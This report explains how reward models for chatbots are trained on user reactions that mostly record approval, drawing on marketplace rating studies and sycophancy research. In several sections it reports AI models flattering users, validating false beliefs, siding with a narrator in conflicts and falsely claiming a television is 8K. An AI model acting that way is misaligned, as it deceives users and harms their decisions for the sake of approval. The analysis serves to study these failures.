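# Reward models trained on user feedback that mostly records approval

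## How user feedback becomes a training reward

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, higher for better responses. To train a chatbot, companies have it write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard method trains the reward model on the judgments of paid annotators. Companies now also train reward models on what users do in the product, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, adding a heart to a message, copying an answer or accepting a suggested line of code.

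These reactions cost little to collect and come from the people who use the product. But many products record when a user likes a response and not when the user dislikes it, so the reward model has plenty of approval to learn from and little or no reliable disapproval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company named a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a likely contributor.

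### The two stages of training

The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Engineers first fit a reward model to human judgments, then train the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF alongside two other kinds of training that turn a raw language model into a usable one: imitation of good example responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. RLHF deals mostly with style and with preferences that people find hard to spell out. User reactions are attractive there because no program can check the responses, which also means there is little other evidence to contradict them.

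In the usual version of the first stage, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects those choices to scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.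 Adding ten points to every score would not change how well the model fits the data.

A user usually sees one response at a time and either reacts to it or moves on, so engineers typically fit a classifier to single responses rather than pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta labelled a response 1 if a user had attached a heart emoji (a "Love" reaction) and 0 otherwise, then trained a language model to estimate the probability p of a heart. The training loss is −log p for a response that drew a heart and −log(1 − p) for one that did not. In this report, a naive reward model is a classifier trained this way, with approvals entered as 1 and silence as 0. A company can also use such classifiers alongside a reward model trained on pairs. For the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*,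 took their main reward from a Bradley-Terry model of annotators' choices and fitted separate classifiers to user reactions.

Every comparison includes a response that somebody read and ranked below another, but a 0 in the classifier's data may mark a response that the user liked or never finished reading. The responses in a comparison also answer the same prompt and are judged by the same person, while the classifier pools responses to different prompts from different people. Its score therefore also reflects how likely particular prompts and people are to produce reactions.

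Even paired votes lose part of this protection when they come from users, because users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to prefer such answers anyway. A reward model fitted to their votes can easily learn to reward jargon itself, even in answers to laypeople.

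In the second stage, the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well. Without a restraint, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit the reward model's errors. The standard restraint is to subtract a penalty from each response's reward. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model. A response that has become a hundred times as likely therefore loses twice as much reward as one that has become ten times as likely. Averaged over the policy's responses, this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name. A heavy penalty limits the policy to changes that raise the reward model's score a lot, while a light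 one allows more drift.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The policy generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. A company can do this live and show users the top response, or it can collect the top responses, train the policy to imitate them, and repeat the process with the retrained policy. Han and colleagues used the second method with N = 4 and kept a KL penalty. Nie and colleagues also discarded the top response if its score fell below a threshold.

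A score built from user reactions is usually only one part of the reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response among the considerations behind its reward signals, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

### Feedback channels

What a company can learn from its users depends first on what its product logs. Nie and colleagues tried thumbs, hearts, written comments (which they read as a sign that the response needed improvement) and whether the user continued the conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses copying, liking and sharing. Two papers cover the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept, and *Improving Composer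 through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) tracks whether a coding agent's edits remain in the user's code. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a site that shows two unnamed models side by side, collects reactions to single messages as well as an overall vote.

| Channel | Counts as positive | Counts as negative | What silence can mean |
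|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | The user had a view and did not bother to press, or had no strong view |
| Heart reaction | A heart | Nothing | Liked it, disliked it, or never uses reactions |
| Copying or sharing | The user copies or shares the response | Nothing | Read it, found it useful and had no need of a copy; or found it useless |
| Code suggestion | The programmer accepts it | The editor shows it and the programmer does not accept | A refusal, or typing too fast to notice |
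| Agent's code edits | The edit stays in the code | The user removes or rewrites it | Nobody has reviewed the edit yet |
| Continuing the conversation | Another message within ten minutes | No message in that time | The answer settled the question, or the user gave up |
| Content of the next message | Thanks or praise | A complaint or correction | The user has moved on to another request |
| Side-by-side vote | The chosen response | The other response | The user skipped the vote |

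A missing reaction is much stronger evidence for some kinds of feedback than for others. A code suggestion appears at the programmer's cursor, so typing past it is close to rejecting it, and Cursor counts it as a rejection. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues present, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by showing nothing when it estimates that p is below 25%. A missing heart can't be treated as a rejection in the same way, because reacting to a message is optional and a user who reads on without leaving a heart has told the company very little.

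Users' next messages, by contrast, contain more criticism than praise. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort 10,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no view of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. People who need a better answer have a reason to say what was wrong with the last one, but few stop to say thanks. Negative examples are therefore scarce only in some channels, mainly buttons and one-tap actions, and a company that reads its users' messages will find many complaints.

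Complaints also have defects. Some of the negative messages in WildChat came from users whose sensitive requests the chatbot had rightly refused. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the content of negative messages could improve a model, and found that it helped on short, human-designed questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Approval, satisfaction and benefit

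Suppose a man wants an 8K television and asks a shopping chatbot whether a certain set has that resolution. The chatbot falsely says it does. He has no way of knowing this and is pleased with the quick, clear reply. That pleasure is satisfaction. He may press thumbs-up, which is approval, or close the window without giving feedback, which is silence. A week later the set arrives, and it is not 8K. Benefit is whether the response served his interests, and here it harmed him, whether or not he pressed thumbs-up.

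In an experiment with simulated customers, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a small language model on ratings given straight after the conversation. In one example, the model told a customer that two televisions met an 8K requirement when neither did. To measure benefit separately from satisfaction, the researchers scored the outcome of the purchase: −1 if the chosen product missed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a product that met the requirement at the lowest available price. On this scale, telling the customer that none of the televisions is 8K scores higher than the pleasing but false answer, even if it disappoints the customer at the time.

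The log of reactions is an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot benefits its users, which is what its maker ought to care about. Satisfied users may not respond, so approval undercounts satisfaction. Users may also approve of responses that don't benefit them. Fixing the first problem would not fix the second, because a reward model that predicted satisfaction perfectly would still give the false answer about the television a high score.

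The first gap has a convenient notation. Let r be the probability that a response satisfies the user, and let e be the propensity, meaning the probability that a satisfied user records approval of it. If dissatisfied users never record approval, then

P(approval) = r × e

The condition is a simplification, since Han and colleagues report that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of split when they treat copying an answer as the joint result of liking it and taking the trouble to act. They also observe that how often people take that trouble depends on the kind of response. People copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they enjoyed.

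Suppose 80% of users like a response (r = 0.8) and 2% of those who like it press thumbs-up (e = 0.02). The approval rate is then 1.6%. About four in five of the remaining 98.4% also liked the response, but a naive reward model counts every silent user as a 0.

Statisticians call a record of this type positive-unlabeled (PU) data. Some of the positives are labelled, and everything else is an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives examples from outside chatbots. In online advertising, a click marks an advertisement as interesting, but many interesting advertisements go unclicked. Medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not those they have missed. The data alone cannot show whether an unlabelled example is positive or negative, so any method for learning from PU data has to add an assumption,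 either about how positives come to be labelled or about how positives and negatives are distributed.

Hearts and copy actions produce strictly positive-unlabelled (PU) data. Thumbs ratings also include labelled negatives, but this difference shrinks if dissatisfied users seldom press thumbs-down.

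## Who gives feedback, and why most of it can be positive

A user who has read a response can approve of it, disapprove of it or do nothing. Pressing a feedback button takes a moment's attention and rarely benefits the user, so most users usually do nothing. Those who do give feedback have some extra reason to, and satisfied users may have such a reason more or less often than dissatisfied ones.

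Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users one response each, and 700 of them are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 1% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company logs 28 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down. Approvals make up 90% of the votes, although only 70% of the users are satisfied. The other 969 users don't vote, and 297 of them, almost a third, are dissatisfied.

In the notation introduced earlier, r = 0.7 and e = 0.04. Let d be the probability that a dissatisfied user records disapproval, here 0.01. If nobody presses the wrong button, then on average

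approvals / disapprovals = (r / (1 − r)) × (e / d)

There are about 2.3 satisfied users for every dissatisfied one. Because satisfied users are four times as likely to respond, the log contains about 9.3 approvals for every disapproval. The two response rates differ by only 3 percentage points, but this has a large effect because so few users respond. The same difference would hardly matter if most users did.

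The company sees the counts and not the rates behind them, and many combinations of rates produce the same counts:

| Responses that satisfied, out of 1,000 | Satisfied users who press thumbs-up (e) | Dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down (d) | Resulting log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.6% | 0.6% | 28 up, 3 down |
| 700 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 28 up, 3 down |
| 900 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 28 up, 3 down |
| 970 | 2.9% | 10.0% | 28 up, 3 down |

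If 900 responses satisfied users, both groups reported at nearly the same rate and the 90% approval figure is accurate. If 970 did, dissatisfied users reported at a higher rate and the figure is too low. More data of the same kind would not show which case is true, because 10,000 responses would yield about 280 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and every row would fit as well as before. The log provides two independent numbers, the thumbs-up rate and the thumbs-down rate, but there are three unknowns. As with PU data, estimating r requires another assumption or information from outside the log.

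### Measured shares of approval

Anthropic's chatbot Claude has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions on Claude.ai from October 2024 to November 2025. They took almost exactly the same number from each full month, so the total doesn't show how often Claude's users vote, but the sample does show how the votes split between the two buttons.

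Three other sources cover smaller products. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports votes on two versions of a public chatbot from Meta, but lists only the likes and the two most common reasons for a dislike, so its figures give an upper limit on the positive share. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system criticises research papers and users can like or dislike each of its comments. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studies nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google.

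| Product | Messages or comments that drew a vote | Thumbs-up as a share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Not given | 79.8% |
| BlenderBot 3, smaller model | At least 6% | At most 55% |
| BlenderBot 3, larger model | At least 6% | At most 64% |
| AI reviewer of research papers | 2.5% | 59% |
| Google's internal coding assistant | 0.6% | Not given |

Claude and the paper reviewer both received more approval than disapproval, though by a smaller margin than in the 1,000-response example. For BlenderBot 3, we can't tell from the ceilings whether likes outnumbered dislikes. In the data of Han and colleagues, users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses, and hearts have no negative counterpart. Peng and colleagues found that users' next messages leaned towards criticism. So do those in the collection behind *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which has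 about 15 complaints or corrections for every positive message.

A product with a thumbs-down button can therefore collect plenty of negative examples. The Claude sample alone contains about 114,000. But the company doesn't know how well those votes represent everyone who was dissatisfied, or even whether people are more likely to vote when satisfied or dissatisfied. Claude's users gave about four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. If 60% of responses satisfied them, they were about 2.6 times as likely to vote when satisfied as when dissatisfied. If 90% did, they were more than twice as likely to vote when dissatisfied.

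Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Thumbs-up made up 72.8% of Claude's votes in December 2024 and 83.7% in July 2025. The rise could be due to better models, or to a change in who votes or what they use Claude for. Sharma and colleagues found that software development's share of the rated conversations shrank over the period. They also warn that people may vote mainly on responses that were notably helpful or bad, in which case a company would learn least from the votes about ordinary responses.

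A thumbs-down doesn't always mean the response was bad, either. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a language model to sort the website's 283 disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 71% of the comments were unhelpful, mostly because they raised false alarms or trivial points. In another 22%, the AI had made a correct point that the user dismissed. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to penalize some valid criticism.

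### Who presses the buttons

The most detailed survey of people who use ChatGPT's feedback features dates from May 2023, six months after its launch. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recruited 526 ChatGPT users through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They screened candidates on Prolific with questions about chatbot use and feedback, so the sample leans towards people who give feedback. The researchers stress that it does not represent ChatGPT users in general. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in some depth before they tried ChatGPT.

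Of the 526 respondents, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated response against the original, and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the three features, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they did not know the option existed. Some missing feedback therefore comes from users who did not know they could give it, and its absence carries no information about the response.

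Just over half of the people who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This seems inconsistent with the rate at Google, where Nam and colleagues found votes on about one turn in 180. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts sessions and the second counts turns, so a long session with one vote counts in full. Recruitment explains another part, and people may also overstate how often they vote. But both findings could be right if a small group of habitual voters supplies most of the feedback. If 5% of users vote on a fifth of the responses they receive and nobody else votes, the overall rate is 1%, and a reward model trained on the votes learns only those users' preferences.

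Cooper and Zafiroglu asked only the 152 people who had written comments about their motives. The most common motive was contributing to AI development, followed by giving feedback about a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting new features. Concern about the social or ethical effects of a response came last among the listed options. These are mostly the motives of volunteer testers, and people who see themselves that way have a reason to report failures as well as successes. The survey doesn't show whether people who tap a thumb without writing anything have the same motives.

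### Silence and courtesy in online marketplaces

Economists found the same problem two decades ago on eBay, where buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale and nearly all the ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, collected data on 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left a rating in 68% of them, and 98.98% of those ratings were positive, 0.47% neutral and 0.55% negative.

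Their method depends on having two raters per sale. Sellers stayed silent 16% of the time when the buyer posted a positive rating, and 44% of the time when the buyer posted a neutral or negative one. A sale that goes badly for one side tends to go badly for the other, so the pattern suggests that people who had a bad experience often keep quiet about it. Dellarocas and Wood fitted a statistical model to all the combinations of rating and silence, and to the time each rating arrived. They also proved that an analyst cannot separate what happened from how readily people report it, even with ratings from both sides, without adding an assumption. They assumed that traders either report honestly or stay silent.

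On that assumption, buyers came away satisfied from 78.9% of sales, mildly dissatisfied from 20.4% and very dissatisfied from 0.7%. The model also gave the probability that each kind of buyer would post a rating if the seller had not yet done so:

| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of sales | Probability of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
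| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% (95% interval: 52% to 97%) |

Furious buyers left ratings, apparently at about the same rate as happy ones. Mildly disappointed buyers, who made up a fifth of all buyers, were missing from the ratings.

The order of the ratings offers some evidence on why. Once a seller had posted a positive rating, satisfied buyers became about 3.3 times as likely to post one too at any given moment, and mildly dissatisfied buyers became about a third as likely to report their disappointment, which looks like returning a favour. But very dissatisfied buyers became about 2.5 times as likely to complain. A seller could rate a sale only once, so after a positive rating the buyer no longer had to fear a negative one in return. That fear had some basis, since sellers with a complaint of their own became about five times as likely to post it after receiving a negative rating.

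Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) gives later figures that don't depend on a statistical model. Of 44 million US eBay transactions in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback and 1% led to a formal dispute. Opening a dispute presumably takes more work than leaving a bad rating, so laziness cannot fully explain the missing ratings. But unlike a bad rating, a dispute may get the buyer's money back.

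Ratings can become too positive because dissatisfied people stay silent, and also because they may give good ratings anyway. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studies an online labour market where employers hire freelancers and then rate them from one to five stars. About 82% of employers left a rating, so silence was a minor problem there. Yet the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end, in 2016. Four other marketplaces showed similar increases.

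To help test whether better work caused that rise, we can compare public ratings with a private question the platform added in April 2013, which asked employers whether they would hire the same person again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who chose "definitely not", 28% publicly awarded more than four stars. Almost nobody gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating. When the platform switched to a private score from 0 to 10, the average private score fell over the following months while the public average for the same contracts rose slightly.

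The researchers also trained a model on employers' early written comments to predict the number of stars, then applied it to later comments. More than half of the rise in scores over six years was not reflected in the comments, which suggests that employers had lowered their standards.

The platform hid each side's rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed, so neither could retaliate with a bad rating. Employers still had reasons to be generous. In the platform's surveys, some said they feared other kinds of retaliation, others said they did not want to harm the freelancer, and 20% had felt pressure to leave a better public rating. A later change to the site supports these explanations. After ten months, the platform began showing prospective employers averages of the private scores, in batches that hid who had given which score. The private scores began to rise at once, while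 the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Even with anonymity, employers scored less candidly once a low score could hurt a freelancer's chances of getting work.

These findings also weaken the eBay estimate. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that dissatisfied traders never post praise, but a sizeable minority of dissatisfied employers did post it. If eBay's buyers behaved similarly, the true share of satisfied buyers was below 79%.

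### Which causes apply to chatbots

Fear of retaliation hardly applies to chatbot ratings, because a chatbot does not rate its users and companies do not publish individual votes under users' names. Users also have no freelancer's livelihood to protect when they give a thumbs-down. Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise in labour-market ratings to that concern, so their explanation gives no reason to expect chatbot ratings to inflate in the same way. A chatbot's thumbs are more like the labour market's private feedback question than its public star ratings. Before the platform began publishing the answers to that question, about 85% of them were favourable.

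Ordinary politeness is harder to rule out as a reason for mostly positive feedback. Nam and colleagues cite a theory from the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers without noticing. But in their logs, about 7% of turns contained a negative follow-up and about 1% a positive one, and a few developers swore at the assistant. These users showed little reluctance to offend a coding tool. People who talk to a companion character may be gentler, but the evidence from Google cannot show whether they are.

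Even where a chatbot has a negative button, using it often involves more work than using the positive one. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline for interface designers, recommends that a thumbs-down open a dialogue box with a question, a set of options and room for a comment. In ChatGPT, both thumbs opened a text window in May 2023, and a year later Cooper and Zafiroglu found that a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaints to choose from. If the product logs the vote before the box appears, the vote is kept even when the user closes the box, but remembering the box may discourage that user from giving another thumbs-down.

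The extra step does not always stop people from giving negative feedback. *BlenderBot 3* asked for a reason after every thumbs-down, and the two most common complaints alone still added up to more than half the number of likes. Labels can also distort a record. On the paper-review website, users could mark a comment they had dealt with as resolved. They did so for 24% of the comments they liked and 41% of those they disliked, so many of them seem to have used the button to get rid of comments they disagreed with. A company that counted "resolved" as approval would have recorded those rejections as positive feedback.

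The corrections that chatbot users write in their next messages closely resemble the eBay disputes. Dissatisfied users have a reason to write a correction instead of clicking thumbs-down, since only the correction may bring a better answer in that conversation. Satisfied users have nothing to correct, and the easiest way for them to react is to click a button. The button can therefore collect mostly approval, even from the same people who often complain in their messages.

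Some dissatisfied users leave. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether the same developers used the assistant at all in the next four. Those with more negative messages were less likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15 and does not show that bad answers drove them away. If bad answers do drive users away, the logged responses will come increasingly from conversations with people the chatbot already suits, because a user who quits after one bad answer adds only one unrated response, while a contented user may add responses and approvals for months. Even a complete record of what the remaining users thought would leave out everyone who had left.

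Mildly disappointed buyers accounted for most of the missing feedback on eBay, and mildly disappointed chatbot users probably stay silent too. Fear of the seller explains part of the buyers' silence, but a mediocre purchase also gives people little to say. A vague or slightly unhelpful answer matters less than a disappointing coin, and the user can rephrase the question or move on within seconds. If chatbot users do behave like eBay's buyers, most thumbs-down votes come from serious failures, and the reward model gets very few examples of merely poor answers.

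## What users approve of

If every user voted honestly on every response, e and d would both equal 1, and the share of thumbs-up would equal r, the share of responses that satisfied users. But the man who asked about the 8K television would still press thumbs-up, because he would still believe the false answer. Even a complete set of votes records only what users thought when they voted, so it leaves out anything they learned later or never learned.

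How much this matters depends on how easily users can spot a bad response. Let q be the probability that a response contains a serious fault, and let k be the probability that the user notices the fault before voting. If users are satisfied unless they notice a fault, then

r = 1 − qk

Suppose 20% of the responses from both a coding assistant and a relationship advice chatbot are faulty, and users approve of a response unless they notice a fault. If programmers notice 90% of the faults, they approve of 82% of the responses. If people asking for advice notice 10% of the faults, they approve of 98%. Halving the number of faults would raise approval of the code by 9 percentage points and approval of the advice by only 1.

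Suppose that a blunt tone puts off another 5% of users, and that a more flattering style would gain their approval but raise q from 0.2 to 0.3. Approval of the code would gain 5 points from the change of tone and lose 9 from the extra faults, so the blunt style would get more approval. For the advice, the extra faults would lower approval by only 1 point, so the flattering style would come out 4 points ahead. Collecting more votes on the advice would only measure that advantage more precisely. The percentages are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them.

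### What users can check before they vote

Users can judge some responses almost completely right away. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can see whether the result is shorter and still makes the point. A programmer can test code by running it, although a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Answers to factual questions are harder to judge, because people usually ask when they don't know the answer. They may notice a reply that contradicts itself or something they already know, but they will miss most other errors.

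Advice about personal life is even harder to judge, because its results depend on other people and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Users also don't see what the chatbot would have told the other person in a conflict. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pairs of stories that told the same conflict from each party's point of view. On average, the models cleared the narrator of blame in both versions in 48% of the pairs.

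In an earlier experiment, described in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how well people recognise a false but agreeable answer. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they prepared a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The researchers made the test harder by picking each false reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. It was still easier than judging a reply about one's own misconception, because the crowdworkers had no belief of their own to defend.

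The same researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. It scored the agreeable falsehood above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

They also analysed what annotators had rewarded. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 label how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then predicted the annotators' choices from those labels. It was right 71% of the time on comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest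 predictors that annotators would choose a response, although its rank varied with the set-up. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so annotators favoured agreement in close cases but did not choose it regardless of everything else.

### Ratings of flattering advice

Annotators have no stake in the conversations they judge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people rate advice about their own conflicts. They reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

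In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had blamed the person asking, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, while others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to reach the readers' verdict in the same style. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live, eight-turn chat with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

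The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
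| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic advice higher each time, and everyone had to give a rating, so missing ratings cannot explain the result. The preference was modest. In the live chats, the gap in rated quality was 9%, which puts the critical chatbot's average at about 5 out of 7. With thumbs buttons, many participants might have given both versions a thumbs-up. A small average difference can still matter in training, because the policy learns from which responses score higher and the effect can grow as training continues.

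The advice changed participants' judgment more than it changed their ratings. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. Participants also seem not to have noticed the flattery, since Cheng and colleagues report that they described the sycophantic and critical AIs as objective or fair about equally often. Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply thought less of it but were influenced just as much.

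Whether the sycophantic advice was bad for participants is less certain. The imagined disputes had an outside verdict, but participants had no stake in them. In the live chats, participants discussed their own conflicts, but nobody had established who was in the wrong. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became more confident may have been right to. The critical chatbot was also an unusual comparison because it was instructed to find fault whatever the participant had done. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers measured what they intended to do about their conflicts, not what they later did.

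### Votes on conversations that could mislead

*Who's in Charge?*, the source of the Claude voting figures given earlier, looks for the same conflict between approval and benefit in ordinary use. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects, on a four-level scale from none to severe.

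| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the chatbot to rule on right and wrong | The user hands moral judgment over to it systematically |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

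One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, this method identified about one in 1,300 (0.076%) as having severe potential for reality distortion. The other two types were rarer at that level. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. The most common way Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality was by sycophantically validating what the user already believed.

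Those conversations carried no votes, so to study approval the researchers applied the same ratings to the separate set of interactions on which users had voted. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the 79.8% baseline for the whole set. The pattern held across subject areas, so people voting more generously on personal conversations than on code doesn't fully explain it.

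The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, not just the potential for it. Some users had acted on a false belief, and others regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the baseline where a user's actions or value judgments appeared to have been distorted, but above it where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

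This is roughly what the formula r = 1 − qk predicts. People who had discovered a problem disapproved, while people who still held the false belief had no reason to. But the drop is partly built into the method, because the researchers identified harmed users partly by their expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The drop for value judgments may also be based on few votes, since the researchers found no case of that kind in the 1.5 million unrated conversations. They could also detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Asking users for a rating after they know the outcome would reach more of those with regrets.

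Another limit is that the researchers rated whole conversations, while a user may have been voting on the last reply. People who spend hours with a chatbot that agrees with them may also vote favorably whatever it says. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have voted if Claude had challenged them. Cheng and colleagues partly filled this gap by randomly assigning people to receive agreeable or critical advice, and they found a preference in the same direction.

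### Wanting to be told what to do

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that the votes may instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A person who asks for a decision and gets one may have received what they needed. If so, approval matches benefit in those conversations, and the rating method flags risk too readily. This explanation works better for delegated decisions than for false beliefs. Someone may reasonably want a chatbot to plan their afternoon, but hardly anyone wants it to confirm a mistaken belief that their colleagues are spying on them.

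The paper's test of a reward model has the same difficulty. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. They then used best-of-N selection to see which replies a standard reward model favoured. Anthropic had trained this model to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers simulated one reward model that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided such replies.

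Selecting replies with the standard reward model didn't much change the share that were disempowering, even when there were 32 to choose from. The model therefore gave little protection against such replies, but it also favored them less than the users' votes would suggest. The result doesn't show what a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would choose.

It is also hard to tell from the paper's printed examples which reply would have been the right choice. In one, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by one in the afternoon, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. Both replies tell the user to eat and then return to the report. The reward model gave 0.84 to the reply that phrased this as a set of orders, and −0.14 to the one that added that the user knows their own situation best and asked what sounds doable. If the scores work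 as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap implies a 73% probability of preferring the orders. The method counts the orders as disempowering, yet a tired and hungry person might well be better off with them. In most of the printed examples, the two replies offer much the same advice and differ mainly in how firmly they give it. The researchers also acknowledge that the grading was noisy and that similar replies sometimes received different verdicts.

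### How far approval tracks quality

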